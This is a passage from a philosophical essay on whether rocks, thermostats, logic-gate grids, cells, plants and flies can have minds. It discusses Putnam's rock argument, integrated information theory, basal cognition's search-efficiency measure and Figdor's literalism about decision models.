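Even if Chalmers's speculation were true, it would not settle McCarthy's dispute with Searle. A panpsychist who grants the thermostat three faint experiences has no reason to grant it three beliefs. A belief is about something and can be true or false, whereas a bare experience, something like an all-grey field but simpler, need not be about the room's temperature or anything else, and is neither true nor false. Planning requires even more, since a planner must represent a future that has not happened.

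If everything were conscious, we would also learn little about a particular machine by calling it conscious, since the desk under it would be conscious too. Settecase, in *Can We Think Machines Are Conscious?*, discusses the argument that if everything is conscious, artificial intelligence is automatically conscious, and calls it "punting to panpsychism".

The Center on Long-Term Risk essay reaches its conclusion partly by defining computation broadly, as any lawlike transition from input conditions to output conditions. Every physical process is then a computation, and if consciousness is computation, every physical process is conscious. The essay acknowledges that critics may call this "concept creep", and it holds that all the interesting differences are in the kind of computation a thing performs. Hilary Putnam argued that even a stricter definition of computation would not exclude rocks.

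### The rock that runs a program

Putnam's argument, from an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), concerns finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and a table that specifies which state follows which. Block's Coke machine is an example that also has inputs and outputs. Putnam starts with a simpler automaton that has no inputs or outputs and only two states, A and B, each of which leads to the other.

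Roughly, a physical system implements an automaton if we can match its physical states with the automaton's states so that the physical states cause one another in the order the table requires. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) examines Putnam's attempt to show that a rock meets this condition. Radiation from its surroundings keeps changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. We can divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into minutes and call all the exact states the rock passes through in the first minute s₁, those in the second s₂, and so on up to s₇. We then define a new state, *a*, as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and another, *b*, as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", and match them with the automaton's states A and B, respectively.

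| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Grouped state | a | b | a | b | a | b | a |
| State of the automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The rock has run through the sequence ABABABA, but the same method works for other sequences. With a different grouping and more time, the rock would run through the states of any automaton of this kind, however complicated. Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical system implements every such automaton. As Shagrir observes, a human and a rock would then have the same functional organisation, and if that organisation is enough for a mind, almost everything has a mind.

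Chalmers objects that the rock went through the right sequence of states only once. To implement the automaton, it would have to pass from *a* to *b* whenever it was in *a*, however it got there. If someone had kicked the rock at 12:03, it might have entered a state that belongs to neither *a* nor *b*. Putnam tries to prove that *a* causes *b*, but his proof assumes that we already know the conditions around the rock during the next minute, which Chalmers considers hardly more interesting than assuming we know the next state. Many people want to object that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is not a real state of the rock. Chalmers does not rely on this, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support this objection.

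A table may also contain rows that a particular run never uses. Suppose the automaton has two further states, C and D, which lead to each other. The rock never entered C between 12:00 and 12:07, so Putnam's grouping does not match C with anything. He has reproduced only one run of the automaton, called a trace, which leaves out much of what the full table specifies.

Chalmers then repairs the argument on Putnam's behalf. He supposes the rock contains a "clock", any part that goes reliably through a series of states, and a "dial", any part that can be set to many positions and stays where it is put. A mark on the surface might serve as the dial. While the dial is at 1, we match the clock's states with A, B, A, B and so on. While it is at 2, we match them with C, D, C, D. Every row of the table now holds, because the rock would have gone through C and D if the dial had been at 2, even if nobody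 ever moved it there. So any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs.

He concludes that these automata are too simple to describe a mind. Each goes through a fixed sequence of states, like a wind-up toy, whereas a person would have acted differently if events had gone differently. An automaton with inputs can capture this, because its next state can depend on what happens to it. Requiring inputs also excludes the rock, which does not respond to questions or coins in the right way.

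A version of the problem remains even when the definition includes inputs. Suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 in either case. If the simple machine also has a dial and a memory that stores every input, it will be in a different state after each possible history of inputs. We can then match each of those states with the state the prime tester would have reached after the same history, so by the definition the simple machine implements the prime tester. By the same reasoning, any two people who behaved alike would be mentally alike as long as each carried a video camera and a dial. Functionalism would then be almost the same as behaviourism, which functionalists had hoped to improve on.

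Chalmers responds by requiring that the states have parts. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list such as [S¹, S², S³], and the table specifies how each part's next value depends on the present values of all the parts and on the input. In a physical system, each part must have its own region of space, and the system must respond correctly to every combination of values, including those that never occur. A system can no longer meet the definition just by storing a list of its inputs, because each part would have to keep a record of all the parts at every step. With three parts, the records triple in size at each step. After 100 steps they are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times their original size, and the system would soon be larger than the known universe.

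He admits that his definition is still not quite right. It would count the impossibly large system as an implementation if that system could exist. He thinks it shouldn't count, but he leaves open exactly how to exclude it. The requirement of separate regions may also exclude too much. A computer with virtual memory moves the same item from place to place as space becomes free, and we still want to say that it runs its program.

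### Events that never happened

Chalmers relies heavily on what a system would have done in other circumstances. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. If experience depends only on what actually happens in a system, such a trace might be enough for experience, and the rock could again count as having it.

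Chalmers mentions an argument by Tim Maudlin that supports the same conclusion. Suppose someone blocks a connection in a currently inactive part of a system. The system would now respond differently in some situations, but none of those situations arises. Maudlin suggests that this could hardly change or remove an experience the system is having. This is a real difficulty for the view that experience consists in computation, but a much smaller one for belief and planning. When we say that a driver planned her route around a closed bridge, we partly mean that she would have taken another road if the bridge had been open. We can tell without a theory of experience that a system that merely repeats a planner's movements does not plan.

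Even for cognitive abilities, however, statements about what would have happened need careful handling. Suppose a device would scramble a woman's brain if she heard a certain word, which she never does. Many statements about how she would respond are now false, but she thinks as well as she did before. Koons and Pruss, in *Must Functionalists Be Aristotelians?*, argue that examples of this kind are devastating for any functionalism that defines functions by conditionals, and they recommend an Aristotelian theory of powers instead.

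### The bucket of water that sells Coke

In *Online Papers*, Godfrey-Smith says his 2009 article "Triviality Arguments Against Functionalism" examines the charge that a functional description either applies trivially to any complex system or only describes behaviour. He discusses Putnam and Chalmers, among others, and extends the earlier arguments. Schiller, in *The Swapping Constraint*, quotes Godfrey-Smith's main example, a bucket of water.

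Suppose a Coke costs 15 cents and the machine takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins. The machine needs three internal states, one each for having received nothing, 5 cents and 10 cents. It also needs three outputs: nothing, a Coke, or a Coke with 5 cents in change. Now suppose we drop the coins into a bucket of water instead. Each coin leaves the water in a new state and produces a unique pattern of ripples. A device at the surface detects each pattern and assigns it one of the three outputs. With the right assignments, the bucket and device give the same outputs as the machine for the same coins, and we can group the states of the water so that they match the machine's three internal states.

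Godfrey-Smith calls the part of a system that connects it to its surroundings, such as the retina in a human, the transducer layer. He claims that any sufficiently complex system would behave just like an intelligent agent if we changed only this layer. An obvious objection is that the sorting device is responsible for all of the behavior. It needs 14 entries for three coins, one for each pattern, and about two million for 20 coins, whereas a real Coke machine needs only six rules. But it is hard to turn this objection into a definition. Functionalists wanted to allow minds made of very different materials, so they placed few limits on which physical states may count as the same functional state, and with so few limits the bucket qualifies too.

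Godfrey-Smith concludes that there must be some limit on which physical states we may group together. Schiller's proposed limit is that two physical states count as the same computational state only if we could exchange them without disturbing the organisation of the system. Two slightly different arrangements of the levers in a Coke machine that both register 5 cents would pass this test. Two states of the water would fail, because exchanging them would change the ripples and someone would have to rebuild the sorting device. The proposal is attractive, but it may be too strict for things that age. A part of an old man's brain might not work properly if we returned it to its childhood condition, and we would not want to conclude that he has never had the same belief at both ages.

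Another approach is to stop looking for a definition. *Computational Implementation* (2016) treats the physical realisation of a computation as a basic concept, on the ground that "cause", "person" and "knowledge" also resist definition in other terms. This blocks the argument about the rock, but it is less useful for resolving disagreements about difficult cases.

Putnam's result shows that the definition he started with is trivial, but it does not show that thinking is not computation. Very few things satisfy a definition that also requires structured states and correct responses to inputs, so we learn something when we find that a system satisfies it.

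### Integrated information

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi took a different approach with integrated information theory (IIT), which is about experience rather than belief or planning. It identifies consciousness with a quantity called Φ (phi). In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains Φ as the amount of information in a system that can't be found in its separate parts.

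To calculate it, divide the system into two parts, A and B. Hold the present state of B fixed, choose the present state of A at random, and measure how uncertain the next state of B becomes. The result, in bits, is the effective information from A to B. Then do the same in the other direction and add the two:

*Φ(A,B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)*

If two on/off switches each copy their own previous position, neither affects the other, and the total effective information between them is 0 bits. If each copies the other's previous position, the effective information is 1 bit in each direction, and the total is 2. For a larger system, one compares every possible division, correcting for parts of unequal size, and picks the one across which the parts influence each other least. Φ is the total for that division, so it is high only if a lot of information crosses every possible division.

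On this measure, a thermostat or a light sensor has a very small amount of consciousness. Aaronson notes that Tononi readily accepts this. But Tononi and Koch (2014) write in *Consciousness* that heaps of sand, groups of people and feed-forward networks, in which signals travel in one direction only, have no consciousness. They add that digital computers would experience "next to nothing", even while running a faithful simulation of a human brain. A functionalist would consider this last claim clearly chauvinist, so the theory is open to both of Block's charges, liberalism and chauvinism.

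IIT's position on groups has an odd exception, because the theory holds that only the system with the highest Φ among overlapping systems is conscious. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* points out that if people in a group communicated so intensely that the group's Φ exceeded their own, the group would become conscious and its members would stop being conscious. The same rule offers an answer to the combination problem, since it picks out one mind and excludes the smaller ones within it.

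Aaronson objects that the theory would make some simple systems far more conscious than we are. He does not mind if it makes thermostats slightly conscious. One of the systems he objects to takes a list of *n* numbers, uses them as the coefficients of a polynomial, and calculates the polynomial's value at *n* points. From the list 3, 1, 2, for example, it forms 3 + x + 2x², and at x = 1, 2 and 3 it gets 6, 13 and 24. (It does the arithmetic modulo a large prime number, *p*, so the results stay below *p*.) Changing any one coefficient changes all three results. However you divide the system, as much information as possible passes between the parts.

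The corrected value is in fact the same for every division, so the definition doesn't settle which one to use. Aaronson gets round this by using half as many points and calculating each value twice. One division now has the lowest corrected value, and

*Φ = (n/2) log₂ p,*

which is half of all the information that the system can hold. He had to make the system less integrated to give it a definite high score, and he suspects that this shows a weakness in the definition. If *n* were about 10¹⁴, which he thinks existing computers could manage, Φ would exceed any plausible estimate for the human brain. Yet the system only evaluates polynomials. CD and DVD players use the same mathematics to correct errors, and nobody supposes that starting one up creates a mind.

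Aaronson argues that Φ need not be much lower in a real circuit, where each component connects to only a few others, because engineers already know how to get a similar effect from sparse connections. They can use an expander, a network that has few connections but is still hard to cut in two. Some error-correcting codes use expanders.

### Tononi's conscious grid

In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson quotes and discusses Tononi's 14-page reply. Tononi set aside some differences between versions of Φ and accepted the main conclusion that a large expander made of XOR gates, simple electronic components that compare their inputs, would be conscious. He added that even a flat square grid of these gates would be conscious. According to Aaronson, the Φ of such a grid grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates, so a million gates would give a Φ on the order of a thousand. If the same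 gates stood in a single line, Φ would remain tiny however long the line was, and on Tononi's theory the line would not be conscious.

Tononi gave several reasons for believing that a grid of logic gates can be conscious. He derives Φ from postulates about how a physical system must be organised to support experience. For instance, it must affect its own future states and form a unified whole. Aaronson finds the postulates unclear and cannot see how they lead to Tononi's formula, which had been revised several times. Tononi also argues that even when we look at a blank wall, we are aware of many locations and of which are near, far from, above or below one another. He thinks a grid has the right causal structure to produce such an experience of space. Aaronson replies that a rope also looks structured, with some points to the left of others, yet a line of gates has no experience according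 to the theory.

The evidence from neuroscience is a better reason. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cerebral cortex, but removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness. IIT can explain this, because the cerebellum's modules have few connections with their neighbours and so integrate little information. Aaronson objects that Tononi cannot use this result and also disregard common sense about the grid. We know that people without a cerebellum are still conscious, but we only assume that the cerebellum has no separate consciousness of its own, just as we assume that a grid has none. *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* (Ellia, Hendren and colleagues, 2021), which Tononi co-wrote, defends his general approach by arguing that science should not confine itself to accounting for objective properties. That may be so, but it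 does not settle which assumptions about grids and cerebellums to keep.

The scientific dispute became bitter in 2023. SelfAwarePatterns' *Integrated information theory as pseudoscience?* (2023) describes a week of argument that began with the neuroscientist Steve Fleming's concerns about press coverage of an experiment. In the same month, more than 100 researchers called IIT pseudoscience in an open letter. Supporters of IIT had agreed in advance on the experiment with supporters of a rival, global neuronal workspace theory, which identifies consciousness with the sharing of information across the brain. The Cogitate Consortium recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images, and published its full results in *Nature* in 2025. Some results agreed with each theory, but the researchers did not find the sustained synchronisation at the back of the brain that IIT predicted,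 or the burst of activity at the end of an image that the workspace theory predicted. That year critics and supporters of IIT also argued in *Nature Neuroscience* over whether it was a scientific theory. The experiment could not settle whether a grid is conscious, because it depended on people who could say what they had seen.

### When a surprising case counts against a theory

Brette, in *Notes on consciousness. (IX) Why Integrated Information Theory fails*, rejects IIT but thinks its implication that a light sensor is conscious is a poor reason for doing so. A true theory can conflict with intuition, as relativity does when it implies that a fast traveller ages more slowly than people who stay at home. Physicists can test that implication by comparing a moving clock with a stationary one, but Aaronson (2019) points out in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* that there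 is no independent consciousness meter for checking a theory's predictions.

In his reply to Tononi, Aaronson argues that we must begin with clear examples. If a new thermometer showed boiling water to be colder than ice, we would conclude that it was measuring something other than heat, because part of what we mean by heat is whatever boiling water has more of than ice. Modern physics changed our understanding of heat by explaining it in terms of the motion of molecules, but boiling water is still hotter than ice under that explanation. Aaronson thinks that "people are conscious and toasters are not" has a similar place in our understanding of consciousness. A good theory might still surprise us about unclear cases, such as fish, foetuses and patients in comas.

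The comparison is strong but not exact. We can feel the difference between ice and boiling water, and many other effects confirm it, but we can't directly observe whether a toaster feels anything. Our confidence that it doesn't rests mostly on how little toasters resemble the things we know to be conscious, and people once denied that fish could feel pain for similar reasons.

A surprising case is therefore an objection to a theory only under certain conditions. One is that the theory includes nearly everything, so it no longer distinguishes one thing from another. Putnam's rock shows that a loose definition of computation has this fault. Panpsychism includes everything but need not have this fault, because a panpsychist can say that things differ in their experiences, just as they differ in mass, though she then has to say what the differences in experience are.

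The other condition is that our intuition about the case has independent support. The objection to the conscious grid depends on this condition, because IIT excludes far too much to be trivial. The support is modest, because although nothing a grid does gives us reason to think it feels anything, this does not prove that it feels nothing. Tononi's position has a similar weakness, because his best evidence comes from human brains. That evidence may show that the parts of the brain that integrate more information matter more to consciousness, and Aaronson accepts that high integration might even be necessary for consciousness. But concluding that the grid is conscious requires integration to be sufficient, and no observation of a brain has shown that.

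## Do cells and plants think, or has the word been stretched?

Living things without brains are a harder case than rocks or grids of logic gates, because they find food, avoid harm and repair their injuries. Researchers in the field of basal cognition study these abilities in bacteria, slime moulds, plants and ordinary animal cells. They use words such as "memory", "learning" and "decision" to describe what they find, and many mean them literally.

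A review of research on slime moulds, *Thoughts from the forest floor*, gives the field's basic argument. All organisms live in a complex, changing and dangerous world, so all would benefit from detecting, storing and learning from information about it. Complex cognition must also have evolved from something simpler. It therefore seems strange to reserve the word "cognition" for the minority of organisms that have nervous systems. This is a good reason to look for cognition in slime moulds, but it isn't proof that they have any, since many animals lack traits that would benefit them, such as wings.

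In 2020, Pamela Lyon proposed a working definition of cognition that does not mention neurons. Under this definition, cognition consists of the senses and other information-processing mechanisms an organism has for "becoming familiar with, valuing, and interacting productively with features of its environment", so that it can survive, grow and reproduce. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) adopt it as their starting point in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*. Lyon and Cheng give the example of *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium that hunts in groups and at other times gathers into structures called fruiting bodies. They find it hard to imagine how the bacteria could coordinate without processing information about one another, but admit that it remains to be seen whether scientists will adopt such a broad conception of cognition.

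The definition excludes thermostats, which are not organisms and have no needs of their own. But it seems to include everything alive, and Lyon and Cheng regard cognition as a necessity for all life. If so, calling a microbe cognitive tells a biologist little more than that it is alive. The programme becomes more informative when researchers divide cognition into parts, such as sensing, memory, learning and communication, and ask which of them an organism has. Such claims can turn out to be false. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge a 2021 review by Loy and colleagues, who found that the evidence for associative learning in single-celled organisms has clear limits and that some results did not replicate.

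### Flatworms that regrow their heads

Some of the field's experiments use planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. If someone cuts off both ends of a planarian, the middle piece normally grows one head and one tail. Experimenters changed the pattern of voltages across the worms' tissues with a drug that lets ions pass through cell membranes. The treated worms still had one head, and the genes typical of a head were active only at that end. But when the experimenters cut them, the fragments grew two heads, and did so again in later rounds of cutting. Chis-Ciure and Levin conclude that the voltage pattern is a memory of how many heads to grow after an injury, not a record of how many the worm has now.

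Emmons-Bell and colleagues (2019) kept planarians in a weak solution of barium chloride, which blocks some of the channels that carry ions into and out of cells. Within 72 hours, about 83% of the worms had lost their heads. New tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had normal heads that could tolerate barium. Worms that then spent 30 days in fresh water lost this tolerance, and a second exposure destroyed their heads within 24 hours, so the change was not a permanent genetic one. Gene activity differed between the new heads and normal heads in about 2,700 of 138,026 sequences, or 1.98%.

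Planarians are unlikely to have encountered barium during their evolution, so they probably had no ready-made response, which makes the result impressive. But the researchers measured gene activity only after the new heads were complete, so we can't tell how the cells arrived at that gene activity. The cells may have tried out different responses, or a general reaction to disturbed ion levels may have changed thousands of genes at once. This also isn't a pure case of cognition without neurons, because barium destroys the brain along with the head, but nerve cords still run through the rest of the body.

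### Measuring intelligence as search

Robert Chis-Ciure, who studies consciousness, and Michael Levin, a biologist, hope to make disputes about such cases easier to settle by measuring intelligence. They start from the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, who in 1972 described human problem-solving as a search through a space of possible states. Chis-Ciure and Levin define a problem space as a list of five elements:

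*P = ⟨S, O, C, E, H⟩*

One of their examples is the amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, which crawls towards higher concentrations of a chemical called cyclic AMP.

| Element | Meaning | In the amoeba |
|---|---|---|
| S, states | The relevant conditions the system can be in | Positions on its membrane, divided into about 500 patches |
| O, operators | Elementary moves, each with a cost | Pushing out a bulge (pseudopod) of about 3 µm, roughly every 15 seconds |
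| C, constraints | Moves that are physically impossible | Bulges that would tear the cell's outer layer |
| E, evaluation | A score for each state | The energy the cell spends per unit of distance |
| H, horizon | The number of steps the system looks ahead | About 1 |

They then compare the cost of reaching a goal by the organism's own method with the average cost of reaching it by a random walk, which picks among the permitted moves blindly. The search efficiency is

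*K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent),*

where each τ is an expected cost. K is 0 if the organism does no better than chance, 2 if it is a hundred times more efficient, and negative if it does worse than chance. Each unit of K is worth about 3.32 bits. Chis-Ciure and Levin insist that the comparison is fair only if the random walk takes place in the same problem space, with the same permitted moves and the same costs.

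For the amoeba, they consider a journey of ten cell lengths, or 100 µm. Cells that wander at random spread out at 30 to 40 µm² per minute, so a blind journey takes roughly 100² ÷ 40 = 250 minutes to 100² ÷ 30 = 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They estimate that an amoeba following the chemical takes about 100 seconds, which makes it 150 to 200 times faster and puts K between 2.18 and 2.30. They point out that a different standard formula for the random walk would halve the blind time and lower K by 0.3. Their figure of 100 seconds is harder to accept. If the cell advances 3 µm every 15 seconds, as their own description of its moves suggests, the journey takes about 500 seconds, which is still 30 to 40 times faster than a random walk but lowers K to 1.5 or 1.6.

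The calculation for the barium experiment depends much more on its assumptions. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that a worm can tolerate barium only if it changes the activity of exactly the right ten of the 2,700 genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700. A worm has about 100,000 stem cells, and each takes about 30 hours to divide. If every cell tried a new combination at each division, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worms took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K is about 21.

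Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate conservative, and in one respect it is, because K would be about 38 if the blind search had to choose from all 138,026 sequences. But they also assume that nine correct changes are no better than none. If instead each correct change helps a little, and the cells can detect the improvement, keep it and pass it on, a blind search would be much faster. With 100,000 cells, it could test each of the 2,700 genes about 37 times in one 30-hour cycle, and would find ten changes, one after another, in about 12.5 days. The worms took three times as long, so K would be about −0.5, meaning they did worse than chance. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, so the experiment doesn't yet support any particular value of K.

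The calculation also seems to break the rule about fair comparisons. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe the states of the worm's problem space as cell densities and voltage patterns, but the blind search moves among combinations of genes. They define cost in physical terms, such as energy, but in both examples they measure time.

The horizon estimates are no better supported. For the amoeba, they divide the time that cyclic AMP takes to diffuse across the cell, about 0.33 seconds, by a time step of 0.3 seconds, which gives about 1.1. For the worm, they divide one phase of a stem cell's division cycle, about six hours, by a time step of one second, and get about 22,000. They call this a great expansion in predictive depth, but a process can take a long time without anything in it representing the future. By the same method, with a one-second time step, concrete that hardens over 28 days would have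 a horizon of 2.4 million steps.

### The search efficiency of a thermostat

A thermostat also reaches its goal faster than chance, so it has a K too. Suppose the room is at 15 degrees and the dial is set to 20. In each five-minute step, the room warms by one degree if the furnace is on and cools by one degree if it is off, but it can't get colder than 10. The thermostat keeps the furnace on and reaches 20 degrees in five steps. If a coin toss decides at each step whether the furnace runs, the room takes 80 steps on average.* K is therefore log₁₀(80/5), or about 1.2.

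This number changes if we describe the same thermostat in other ways.

| Blind search | Its cost | Thermostat's cost | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss every 5 minutes, counting time | 80 steps | 5 steps | 1.2 |
| The same, counting fuel | 40 steps with the furnace on | 5 steps with the furnace on | 0.9 |
| A coin toss every 30 seconds, with changes of a tenth of a degree | 7,550 steps | 50 steps | 2.2 |
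| Guessing a full evening's schedule of 70 on/off settings | 1.2 × 10²¹ evenings | 1 evening | 21 |

\*If the room starts *x* steps above the lowest temperature and the target is *N* steps above it, the average is (*N* − *x*)(*N* + *x* + 1). Here *N* = 10 and *x* = 5.

The thermostat works the same way in every row. In the third row, it matches the amoeba only because the coin-tosser makes smaller and more frequent changes. It matches the flatworm in the last row, where, as in the barium calculation, only one combination counts as success and the blind search gets no credit for coming close.

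Chis-Ciure and Levin could accept that a thermostat has a little intelligence, since they think intelligence is a matter of degree. They also acknowledge that K depends on the chosen space, and they consider it a virtue of the method that researchers have to state their choices. This is better than just calling an amoeba clever. But they also want to place amoebas, flatworms and vertebrate brains on one scale. As the thermostat example shows, this will not work, because different problems have different blind searches and we have no rule for choosing them so that a score of 2 means the same thing for each problem.

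If two systems face the same problem in the same space, the comparison is fair, but the blind search then drops out:

*K₁ − K₂ = log₁₀(τ₂ / τ₁)*

If a mutant amoeba takes ten times as long as a normal one to reach food, its K is lower by 1. A biologist could report the tenfold difference without mentioning random walks. The random-walk baseline affects only comparisons between different problems, where the choice of baseline is hardest to justify.

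Chis-Ciure and Levin also quote William James's definition of intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means, which is considerably stricter than beating chance. A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom much faster than a random walk would, but it has only one means of getting there. K does not distinguish a system that always succeeds in one way from a system that finds another way when the first is blocked. The barium experiment is interesting because the worms recovered from an unusual obstacle, and counting how many such obstacles they can overcome would capture this better than K.

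### The mark of the cognitive

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that cognitive science needs a "mark of the cognitive", a condition that all cognitive processes meet and no other processes do. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* calls this a definition-first approach because it starts with a criterion that separates cognition from processes such as metabolism, then applies it to each organism.

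Adams's criterion, as Chis-Ciure and Levin summarise it, is that cognition involves representations with three features. They are about something, they can be wrong, as when a frog mistakes a pellet for a fly, and they represent things under particular aspects. For example, someone can believe that the morning star is bright tonight without believing the same of the evening star, even though both are Venus. Adams says that people who find learning and decisions in cells and plants are using these words loosely or metaphorically, and have not shown that cells and plants represent anything in this sense.

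Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that the two-headed worms do have representations of this kind. The voltage pattern in a one-headed worm can specify two heads, so it represents something that does not yet exist, and development can go wrong when cells misread such patterns. But a thermostat's dial also specifies a temperature that the room does not yet have, and anyone can reset it. The worm's voltage pattern is more complicated than a dial, but the experiment shows only that the worm has a stored target that experimenters can change. It does not show that the worm's cells represent the same thing under two different aspects, which is the most demanding part of Adams's criterion.

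That part may be too demanding. It is easy to test in people, who can tell us that they did not know the two stars were the same, but much harder to test in a newborn baby or a fish. Chis-Ciure and Levin complain that critics who take their criteria from animals with brains have assumed that brains set the standard. Other philosophers doubt that cognitive science needs a mark of cognition. Its many research traditions use the word "cognition" differently, and researchers have made progress without agreeing on a definition, much as biologists have without agreeing on a definition of life.

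Critics also object that chemistry and feedback already explain what these organisms do. When an amoeba crawls towards cyclic AMP, receptors on its surface detect the chemical, and fibres of a protein called actin push out the membrane on that side. Someone who understands each step might ask what the word "decides" adds. But if a chemical explanation were enough to exclude cognition, it would exclude it in brains too, because chemistry also explains how neurons work. Chis-Ciure and Levin similarly say that any system looks like "just physics" if we examine small enough parts of it.

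They would rather judge a mental description by whether it leads to new discoveries, a standard close to McCarthy's test of usefulness. The two-headed worms are perhaps their best example, since someone who thinks of the voltage pattern as a memory will want to try rewriting it. But someone who thought of it as the setting on a controller would want to try the same thing. To show that "memory" is a more useful description than "setting", researchers would need to find an experiment that only the first would lead them to try.

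### The dispute over plants

Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether plants have experiences and whether they can learn. In *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness* (2019), Taiz, Alkon and colleagues criticise "plant neurobiologists", who claim that plants have many of the mental features of animals. They rely on a survey by Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt, who compared the brains and behaviour of many animals and drew up criteria for the emergence of consciousness. Only vertebrates, arthropods such as insects and crabs, and cephalopods such as octopuses met them. Taiz and his colleagues put the chances that plants are conscious at "effectively nil". Taiz told Science News, in *Plants don't have feelings and aren't conscious, a biologist argues*, that nothing in a plant is remotely as complex as an animal's brain.

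Feinberg and Mallatt surveyed only animals, so their criteria may describe how consciousness arose in animals without showing that it could not arise another way. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2021), in *Consciousness and Cognition in Plants*, argue that if consciousness is a biological adaptation, we should not rule out in advance that plants evolved their own form of it. That is a fair reason to keep an open mind, but only that, since it gives us no more reason to believe that an oak has experiences than that a mushroom does.

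In one experiment on learning, researchers repeatedly dropped mimosa plants, which fold their leaves when disturbed, until the plants stopped folding them. The plants might have learned that the drop was harmless, or they might just have been too worn out to respond. To find out which, the researchers shook the plants and found that they could still fold their leaves. In Neuroscience News' *Plants don’t think, they grow*, Taiz objects that the shaking was "quite violent". A stronger stimulus might produce a response even if the plants had become less sensitive, so the test does not rule out sensory adaptation, which involves no learning.

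Monica Gagliano and her colleagues also claimed that pea plants can learn to associate a breeze with light. During training, the direction of a breeze indicated the direction of the light, and afterwards the peas grew towards the breeze even when there was no light. Taiz says that this experiment lacked sufficient controls. The philosopher Chauncey Maher replies to Taiz and his colleagues in a letter titled *Experiment Rather Than Define*. He thinks both sides exaggerate the importance of definitions, and he recommends experiments instead.

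Maher is right that we don't need a definition of consciousness to test whether peas grow towards the breeze more often after training than after the same exposure to breeze and light in random order. Definitions matter more when we interpret a positive result. It would show that peas can form an association, but not that they feel anything, and we would need a further argument to show that they have beliefs about the breeze.

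### The same equation in people and flies

The philosopher Carrie Figdor offers a way to extend psychological words without first defining them. In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), she defends Literalism, the view that scientists who write that flies decide or neurons anticipate are using these verbs literally, to refer to the same capacities as in humans. Literalism is a claim about what the words mean, so the scientists' statements could still be false. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, Figdor allows that humans might be the only things with psychological properties, but she thinks there is good evidence that they are not, mainly from mathematical models.

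Her best-known example is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff developed to describe how people make quick choices between two options. The model treats evidence as a quantity that starts at 0 and drifts towards the correct answer at an average rate *v*, while random noise of strength σ pushes it up and down. The person responds when the quantity reaches either *a*, the right answer, or −*a*, the wrong one. It follows that

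*accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av/σ²))*

*average decision time = (a/v) tanh(av/σ²)*

If *a*, *v* and σ are all 1, the person is right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. If the task becomes harder and *v* falls to 0.5, accuracy drops to 73% and the average time rises to 0.92. If the person then waits for more evidence, raising *a* to 2, accuracy returns to 88% but the average time rises to 3.05. The model therefore explains why people slow down on hard tasks and why they can trade speed for accuracy.

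In 2014, DasGupta and colleagues trained fruit flies to distinguish between two concentrations of the same odour. As the concentrations became more alike, the flies took longer and made more mistakes, in close agreement with the model. Flies with a mutation in a gene called FoxP took longer than normal flies to decide but were no more accurate. In *2. The Evidence*, a blog post about her book, Figdor argues that if we explain our own choices by a decision-making process, and the same model fits the choices of others, the simplest hypothesis is that they have the same process. She compares this to how we infer that other people have minds. In her view, the advantage of a model is that scientists cannot choose whether it fits the data, however little the animal resembles us.

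A matching equation proves little by itself, as Figdor's own examples show. The Lotka-Volterra equations, which describe how numbers of sharks and the fish they eat rise and fall, also fit the relation between wages and jobs, but nobody concludes that wages and jobs are predator and prey. Drayson (2020) makes a similar point in *Why I am not a Literalist*. The equations for liquids can describe the flow of cars on a motorway, which shares certain patterns with a liquid but is not one.

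The drift-diffusion model also fits things that plainly make no decisions. Suppose a charged speck of dust floats midway between two plates, while a weak electric field pulls it towards one of them and air molecules knock it about. The speck's position follows the same equations. If we weaken the field, the speck takes longer to arrive and hits the other plate more often. As Drayson notes, Figdor accepts that even if the model fitted a body of water, we would have good scientific reasons to deny that the water decides anything. Reasons of that kind, and not just the model's fit, must then also settle whether flies make decisions.

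Drayson thinks that some psychological models of human decision-making, other than the drift-diffusion model, count against saying that fruit flies decide. In these models, a person identifies a goal, recalls the available options, chooses a rule for comparing them and applies it. The models do not seem to fit fruit flies. Figdor replies that they are based on an idealised and very complicated human thinker. She has a point, because a person who presses a key in a laboratory may not go through all those steps either, and we still say that she decided. But Drayson also has a point, because the drift-diffusion model leaves out most of what we mean when we say that someone decided to change careers. Smortchkova, in *Pieces of Mind*, a review of Figdor's book, suggests that "decision" may already have been a technical term when scientists applied the model to humans, so extending it to flies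 tells us little about the ordinary word.

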